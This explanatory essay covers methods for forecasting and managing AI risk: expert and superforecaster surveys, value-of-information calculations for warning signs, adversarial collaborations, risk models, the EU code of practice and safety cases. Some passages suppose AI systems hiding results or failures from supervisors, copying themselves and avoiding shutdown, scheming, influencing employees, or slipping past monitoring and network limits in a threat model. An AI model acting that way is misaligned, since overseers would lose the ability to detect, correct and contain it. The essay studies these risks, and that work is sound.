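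Intermediate steps can also separate rival views much faster than quiet years can. The Olympiad result favoured the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Suppose one forecaster had given a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that METR reported in November, and another, hypothetically, had given it 30 per cent. If METR is right, the evidence favours the second by 7.5 to 1, which is as much as 21 quiet years would provide in the argument between the 1 and 10 per cent forecasters. This works only if the two sides disagreed about the step beforehand. Checking a prediction that everyone shared, such as that AI companies would buy more chips, does little to settle the argument.

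This reply is right about the speed of AI progress, and it has already exposed a serious error in one model. It is weaker on danger, because the graded claims in *AI 2027* are mostly about compute, money and coding. Someone who agreed with all of them but expected AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend would have received the same pace multiplier as *AI 2027*. To test that disagreement, both sides would have to predict how models will behave in a specified test before anyone runs it, such as how often next year's models will hide evidence of their own failures.

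## Asking experts what would change their minds

Two camps can't test their disagreement about the danger of AI until they find an observation that would change at least one side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute began looking for such observations in 2022, the year its tournament on existential risk failed to bring forecasters' estimates of AI risk closer together. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament argued in teams from June to October and could win prizes for good explanations. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

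Different expectations about AGI explain little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, some participants gave a second estimate that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The gap hardly mattered for some decisions, though. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

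### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the most informative questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that would raise the estimate a lot and had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by a date such as 2030. The interviewer then asked for stronger signs of risk at later dates. The answers form a tree in which the estimate of extinction risk depends on which events happen.

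The researchers turned these answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. For instance, one expert's worry about AI systems taking away people's rights became a question about 2030. The answer is yes if AI systems keep at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of its population for over a year, or do one of several similar things.

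Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question and then about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. They estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think about extinction if it happened. From these answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's *value of information*, which measures how far the answer is expected to change a person's belief:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

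Here U is the catastrophe and c is the sign. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new belief q is from an old belief p:

KL(q ‖ p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so the researchers report each score as a percentage of the most that person could gain. This maximum is the expected gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the person's current probability that it will.

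Suppose an official puts the chance of a catastrophe from automated AI research at 2 per cent. One possible sign is that an outside evaluator catches AI systems hiding research results from their supervisors. The official gives this a 10 per cent chance, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 11 per cent if it happened and 1 per cent if it didn't. These figures cohere only if the two later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one:

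0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

They do. An official who answered 11 and 2 per cent would have made a mistake, because the sign could then raise the estimate but its absence could never lower it. The simplest measure of the sign's value is the expected shift in belief:

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points

Half of this comes from the case where the sign doesn't appear, which is much more likely than the sign appearing but would change the official's mind only slightly. On the researchers' measure, the sign has a value of about 0.013 out of a maximum of 0.098, so it would remove about 13 per cent of the official's uncertainty.

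A sign can change a belief a lot without changing the decision. In the payoff table for the automation of AI research, building response capacity is the best choice when the chance of take-off is between about 8 and 41 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 20 per cent, and might move to 35 or 15 after seeing a sign, would build capacity either way. A sign that might move someone from 10 per cent to 4 matters more, because waiting is the better choice at 4 per cent.

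### Which questions scored highest

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The interview questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference that would rarely arise by chance alone (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The next table gives average scores for some of the questions, as percentages of the maximum. A separate group of experts also rated most of these questions, with four to six experts rating each one.

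| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
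| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high but safety indicators are poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No well-aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet, by 2030 (platform question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Part of the ninefold advantage comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They chose most of the 13 for doing well in the quick round, with the same eight superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for popularity. People on forecasting platforms mostly pick questions that interest them in their own right. The comparison is good evidence that looking for informative questions helps, and weaker evidence that this kind of interview is the best way to find them. The quick round was also a poor filter. The top question in the table failed it and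 was only added back later by the researchers, so there may be better questions among the 62 that nobody rated carefully.

With so few raters, one person can also change the ranking. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table only a 0.5 per cent chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. That answer scored 25 per cent of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues kept it because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. If the outlier's score is replaced with the average of the other seven, the interview questions for 2030 are still roughly six times as informative as the platform questions, so the main result doesn't depend on it. The order of the questions is much less certain, since none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

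The top question also has a practical defect, because the formula doesn't account for whether a sign would appear early enough to act on. Anyone would learn a great deal from an AI disaster that killed a million people, but by then it would be too late to prevent it.

### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people from opposing camps to work on each other's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

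The sceptics prepared by reading arguments for AI risk. The camps then debated on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent. On the calls they summarised each other's positions and looked for *cruxes*, events (mostly before 2030) that would change their estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

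Neither group's estimates changed much. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even that fall had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were responding to AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

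Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the camps had misunderstood each other, and found moderate evidence that they hadn't, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group, however, began its own summary with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned position left this out. The omission matters because someone who starts from that claim will treat survival as the outcome that needs explaining.

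One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced no such finding. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

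Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose both sides give a sign a 20 per cent chance. A concerned person would move from 25 per cent to 45 if it appeared and to 20 if it didn't, and a sceptic from 2 per cent to 6 or 1. The gap is 23 points now and would become 39 or 19, and the average of those is

0.2 × 39 + 0.8 × 19 = 23

If people who disagree about a risk have coherent beliefs and agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happens to narrow their disagreement on average. A good crux must therefore be an event whose probability they dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term AI developments, so events before 2030 were likely to yield few good cruxes.

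The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90 per cent, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed most about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

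These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had led to the extinction of many others, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary defended relying on such arguments, since no one can justify predicting a break with history just by pointing to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is evidence against it. This reply has some force, but less when the sceptics' records come from questions that resolve within a year or two.

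Adversarial collaborations in other fields also produce few clear changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of researchers who had taken part in one said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said neither had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Less encouragingly, each camp expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. An individual can sensibly learn from respected colleagues, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group may be slow to respond to evidence that each member has already seen.

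### Risk with and without safeguards

Officials also need to know what difference an action would make. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for various AI capabilities, with and without safeguards. These are the median expert's answers:

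| Supposition | Risk in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The first safeguard is that companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's restrictions. The second is a legal requirement for synthetic DNA and RNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds in this scenario, or about nine-tenths.

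Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, that should have raised estimates for 2028 towards 1.5 per cent. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was again 0.3 per cent, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, and some may have thought safeguards had improved. Still, the result suggests that people may react less to an existing capability than others predicted when it was hypothetical.

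Parry and colleagues studied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks for reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models from summer 2025. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the language-model group to complete all three main tasks. In fact, 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (about five people) and 5.2 per cent of the language-model group (about four) completed them. Superforecasters came closest, expecting 8 and 16 per cent, while virologists expected 30 and 40 per cent.

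After learning this, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The range of estimates also narrowed, but the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the agreement may be imitation. A small change seems reasonable, since a trial with nine successes can't rule out a useful effect and much more capable models have come out since. The forecasters said they would respond to a stronger result. If a repeat found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent.

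### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In May and June, the panel answered questions for its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Members gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

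| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures. Someone who would act on a 2 per cent risk can do so without first settling how fast AI will progress. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public's figure was 35 per cent.

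Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The rule was clear, but an official who looked only at the question's formal answer would have missed a major change in what the government was willing to do.

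Wording caused a more serious problem in the panel's first results. Members had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert's answer was 23 per cent. The institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. The two quantities differ, because a member who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer while being sure that most would choose something else. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

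### Promised changes of mind

Most of these studies rely on people's own predictions of how they would respond to evidence, and those predictions may be poor. The starting estimates are also not very stable. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in a follow-up to the conditional trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused the increases. If the exercise was the cause, asking the questions changed the beliefs they were meant to measure.

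The best reply is to check whether people update as they said they would, as McCaslin and colleagues propose. Many of the questions resolve in 2030, but the panel offers an earlier opportunity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel repeated one of its original questions for the first time. Even before anyone checks, a written promise is useful inside an organisation, because an official who has recorded that a certain test result would double their estimate has to explain themselves if the result arrives and the estimate stays the same.

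### Correlation and effect

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone who is choosing a policy. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, a dangerous one with a 2 per cent yearly risk of an epidemic and a safe one with 0.2 per cent, and that screening DNA orders halves the risk in both. Governments are more likely to require screening if they have had a scare, so they do it 80 per cent of the time in the dangerous world and 20 per cent in the safe one. The risk in places with screening is then

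0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%

and in places without it

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%

A perfect forecaster would report a higher risk with screening, although screening halves the risk wherever governments introduce it.

McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and some answers look like inferences about what kind of world we live in. If no well-aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried about extinction, while the superforecasters would become less worried. The superforecasters may have reasoned that there would then probably be no AGI at all.

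The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems stripped many people of their rights by 2030 than if they did not. A reader of the institute's summary made a related objection, that such an event might also shock governments into action and so lower the risk. The researchers replied that only a handful of experts had answered each question, and that the experts may have doubted that it would provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group did expect to become less worried after a series of escalating disasters, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

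A warning sign only needs to correlate with the outcome. A barometer helps people decide whether to take a coat, although it has no effect on the weather. To judge whether to adopt a policy, forecasters should estimate what would happen if a government imposed it now, with everything else as it is. The biological risk study partly did this by holding AI's capabilities fixed while adding the safeguards. The panel's comparison of slow and rapid progress doesn't show the effect of slowing AI down, because a world in which progress slows by itself may differ in many other ways from one in which governments force it to slow.

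## Risk models, safety cases and tests of the decision-maker's understanding

A risk model estimates how much harm to expect and how much adding one safeguard would reduce it if everything else stayed the same. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as combining two tasks. Analysts trace the causal steps from a hazard, such as an AI system's skill at hacking, to a harm, and they estimate how likely each path is and how much damage it would do. A threat model contains only the causal steps.

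### From a threat model to a risk model

The table applies the threat model for automated AI research to a hypothetical company that starts ten large automated projects a year. It gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| An AI system works seriously against its instructions | 10% |
| Staff don't notice in time | 30% |
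| The limits on the system's network access fail | 20% |
| The emergency team can't contain it | 50% |

If all four steps happen, the damage is $20 billion. The expected harm per year is

10 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $600 million

This is an average. The model implies 0.03 disasters a year, or about one every 33 years, so there would be no harm in most years.

The company can now compare safeguards. Better monitoring might halve the chance that staff miss the problem, which would cut the expected harm to $300 million. A faster emergency team might fail 30 per cent of the time instead of 50, leaving $360 million. Stricter network limits might fail 5 per cent of the time instead of 20, leaving $150 million, so they look like the best choice. They would still look best if the damage were $2 billion, because every total would change in the same proportion. The damage figure does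 affect whether the limits are worth their cost.

All these inputs are uncertain, so analysts usually give each one a range. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks a value for every input from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how far the true figure could plausibly be from $600 million. But if the computer picks each value separately, the results won't reflect any common cause that makes several inputs high at once.

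Suppose the company doesn't know whether its future AI systems will be clumsy or skilful when they work against it, and thinks both are equally likely. Staff would miss 10 per cent of clumsy systems and 50 per cent of skilful ones. The network limits would fail against 4 per cent of clumsy systems and 36 per cent of skilful ones. The averages are still 30 and 20 per cent. But the expected harm is $40 million if the systems are clumsy and $1.8 billion if they are skilful, for an average of $920 million. The first calculation was too low because the systems that staff miss are mostly the ones that also defeat the network limits.

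This can change which safeguard is best. If stricter network limits help only against clumsy systems, cutting the failure rate for those systems from 4 to 1 per cent, they reduce the expected harm by $15 million. A faster emergency team would reduce it by $368 million. Before spending money on stricter limits, the company should find out how well they work against its most capable systems.

### Scenarios without estimates and estimates without scenarios

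In work on AI, the two halves of risk modelling, building scenarios and estimating risk, have become disconnected. Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios mostly cover a single field, such as hacking or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain between hazard and harm. Published estimates mostly measure what AI models can do, and researchers often choose what to measure because a test is available, not because a scenario shows it matters. Researchers also tend to ignore dependence between events, which was the mistake in the $600 million figure.

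A capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. If a model's score on a hacking test rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the damage from hacking might triple or hardly change, depending on who uses the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. The company could use a scenario without estimates to see that monitoring and network limits both interrupt the chain, but not to decide which one to buy.

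Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, which all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that engineers can inspect. Touzet and colleagues proposed an arrangement in which developers would build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk set in advance.

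The comparison with nuclear power slightly overstates how well AI risks can be modelled. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that conceal their mistakes. Many inputs to an AI risk model therefore have to come from expert judgement, which has the weaknesses that surveys of experts have revealed.

### A published model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

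*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model has four main inputs: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. The probability of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of completing each step, because the attacker has to complete every step.

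The team began with a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. It took figures from security companies, police, government agencies and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each model. To estimate what AI adds, the team used scores on two sets of 40 tasks, Cybench (hacking competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, calls such a measurement a key risk indicator, meaning indirect evidence of risk.

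Experts then estimated how each input would change as AI mastered harder tasks. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, and gave a range and a reason for each. Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached took part, and they covered only this kind of attack. For the other kinds, the team had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

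A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' estimates. Each run took all its inputs from one expert, so if an expert was pessimistic about several inputs, those pessimistic estimates were used together. This preserves only the dependence between inputs that comes from differences between experts.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. AI that could do all the test tasks increased it further. The main cause of the rise varied between models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team selected only attacks in which it expected AI to help noticeably.

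In the other two models, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI lowered the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would mostly hinder such skilled attackers. Part of the fall also came from the experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. A small chance of enormous damage raises the average, so an estimator who leaves it out lowers the average without having any reason to think people are safer.

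Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with the real ones on ransomware against small businesses. Their probability estimates were close, within 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 per cent lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Multiplying the quantities compounds these differences, so someone who was 70 per cent lower on all three would arrive at a total 97 per cent lower (1 − 0.3³). In the actual results, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

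The human estimates varied in quality too. Some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they were unsure, but the width of other experts' ranges was almost unrelated to how far they were from the group. One expert estimated that an input would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The numbers also dated quickly. The best Cybench score they used was 55 per cent, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of about 93 per cent by July 2026 and rejects Cybench as an indicator because it no longer had room to show progress. The models' structure is more durable than their figures, and another team can replace an estimate without starting again.

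### What the EU's code of practice requires

As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to those models. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin a year later.

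In July 2025 the Commission released a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and not legally binding, but as the default way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign it must still meet the duties in the Act and find another way to show that it does.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with systemic risk. Before a company that has signed the code puts a model on the EU market, it has to complete four steps:

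1. Identify the systemic risks that come from the model, and develop scenarios for each one.
2. Analyse each risk. This includes risk modelling that builds on the scenarios, and an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the company has described and justified beforehand.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and return to step 1.

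On paper, this combines the two tasks that Touzet and colleagues found being done separately. But the estimates may be in words, so a company can comply without calculating a figure like the $600 million. Companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators should compare risk models with limits based on what society will tolerate, which would make it harder for a company to choose a limit that its model already meets.

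Companies also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. Anyone with access to these estimates can later check whether they were right, so the EU's AI Office could in time score them and build up a track record for each company.

How well the AI Office can use this material depends on its staff. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. A regulator without such staff can check that a company has submitted a risk model, but it will struggle to notice when the model treats two connected failures as independent.

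### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one main claim, such as that an AI system will not cause serious harm inside a particular company over the next three months, and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. It is also good practice to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from its evidence.

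Safety cases for AI generally use three arguments: that the system cannot cause the harm, that the controls around it would prevent the harm, or that the system is aligned and so would not try to cause it. The argument from inability gets weaker as systems improve. The argument from control depends on where the system runs, since another company may not have the same controls.

Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it isn't meant to list every path to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. For example, Google DeepMind argued in a safety case published in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind assumed that such harm requires two particular abilities, without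 first listing the paths to harm and showing that each one requires both.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case is now weaker evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. In the past, they could hardly have written it without that understanding. Now AI can produce documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them, and the system under assessment may even help write the documents about itself. Companies are also under pressure to release systems quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny. A director could therefore approve a polished safety case that nobody in the company could defend in conversation.

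### What a decision-maker has to understand

Barrett and colleagues propose a method that would let outsiders check understanding. It builds on Assurance 2.0, an existing approach to writing safety cases, and on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In Elgin's account, someone who understands a subject has a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, and can use it to draw conclusions and act.

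In this method, a decision-maker has to understand four things:

- the *safety justification*, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe;
- the *system in context*, meaning the system itself and the people, equipment and rules around it;
- the *decision*, including its purpose and what follows if it is wrong;
- the *choice of frame*, meaning why this is the decision to make and not some other.

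The choice of frame is the easiest of the four to forget. A robotics company might ask whether it can safely use an AI agent to write code when its real aim is to produce software faster. It could also do that by training its engineers, buying better conventional tools or hiring contractors. If nobody has considered these options, the company may be answering the wrong question, however well it assesses the AI agent. Barrett and colleagues therefore make justifying the frame a requirement for passing, even for someone who understands the other three things.

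Specialists write down the case that the decision-maker understands the risk, then apply four tests to it. One is *internal coherence*, which means that the argument is valid, its parts agree, and it survives a search for defeaters (reasons to doubt it). A document can be coherent for bad reasons, for example because it leaves out awkward facts or dissenting experts, so the specialists also have to look for omissions.

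*Grounding in evidence* concerns where the evidence came from and how strongly it supports each claim. The specialists also examine simplifications, which Elgin calls *felicitous falsehoods*. For example, a physicist may knowingly treat a planet as a single point because this makes the orbit easier to understand and the error is small. A simplification in a safety case must also be "true enough" for the decision.

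*Fit with outside knowledge* means comparing the case with other fields. Where the case departs from accepted practice, its authors have to explain why.

None of this shows what is in the decision-maker's head, so that person writes a separate personal statement. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", and the decision-maker supports it by showing five abilities. These are some of the tests that the team designed:

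| Ability | Sample test |
| --- | --- |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes. The colleague must then be able to restate the dangers and controls correctly. |
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the system could lead to harm. |
| Predict | An expert changes an assumption without warning. Write down which claims become weaker before seeing the expert's answer. |
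| Challenge | Find the two or three errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis. |
| Revise | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation. |

No executive can master every detail, so the method allows people to rely on others if they say where they are doing so and why their trust is reasonable. They also list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they have to fill the gap, justify relying on someone who can, or decline to decide. In the trial, one team member didn't know how the AI model worked internally but judged that the decision didn't depend on it, so no action was needed.

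Jain proposes a similar rule for decisions made with an AI assistant. The assistant would block a decision until every premise behind it had enough evidence, unless the expert overrode the block and the system recorded the risk. Barrett and colleagues' method relies more on the decision-maker's honesty, so it is easier to adopt but also lets people cheat more easily.

### Two trials

In the main trial, four people with varied backgrounds spent 12 weeks playing specialists and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, but found that it covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. The reviewers also took "severe harm" in the safety case to mean more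 than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

The team responded by narrowing the agent's role and adding safeguards to the company's software development process and to the robots. It also changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for developing the safeguards and gathering evidence about them. A mistake in that decision would cost money but injure nobody. Barrett and colleagues regard this as their main finding, because the method improved the project as well as its documentation.

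In one test, the team compared its case with official British guidance on human insiders who betray their employers, and realised it had not considered whether an AI system might influence employees. In another, it examined four simplifications taken from Google DeepMind's case. Three lacked enough evidence, so the team turned them into objections, and it had already replaced the fourth. The safeguards existed only on paper, however, so the team couldn't test how well evidence supported the claims about them.

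The other trial was a sketch. It concerned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty to halt development towards superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues divide its central argument into four claims, all of which have to be true:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- It will not be aligned with human survival.
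- It will overpower human oversight.
- People will get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

They point out that the case for signing the treaty needs two further claims: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. The book argues for these much less fully than for its central argument. Someone could accept that whole argument and still prefer another policy, which readers can easily miss when a book is persuasive.

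Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so the evidence has to come from theories, analogies and experiments on much weaker systems. Barrett and colleagues think the method still works in such cases, although most of the effort goes into checking the simplifications. They suspect nobody could answer all the serious objections to the book's argument. They recommend choosing decisions that increase understanding, such as introducing a system gradually.

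The trials provide some evidence that a team can write the documents and learn from doing so, but not that the method reveals whether a decision-maker understands. The team designed the tests for RobotCorp but did not give them to anyone, and it wrote no personal statement for the book. The method's developer also took part in the project. No comparison team spent 12 weeks examining the same safety case without the method, and such a team might have found many of the same problems.

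Some of the tests also have weak marking, because the decision-makers would mark their own answers to some questions about the decision and its frame. An outside listener or the expert who planted the errors would judge several other tests. Large companies pose a further difficulty, because the chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that this chain of trust is justified.

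A company could quickly try out the personal tests by giving them to managers who had already approved a safety case, half of whom had written a personal statement beforehand. Outside experts who didn't know which managers had written one could then score each manager on how many planted errors they found. If the two groups did equally well, the statement would be little evidence of understanding.

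### False precision and vague words

RobotCorp's safety case also shows how a number can hide a lack of understanding. Its main claim was that the coding agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allotted half of this risk to human malice and split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. These figures were targets rather than estimates, and nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000. The decision depended on that figure, but one team member listed it as something they did not grasp at all.

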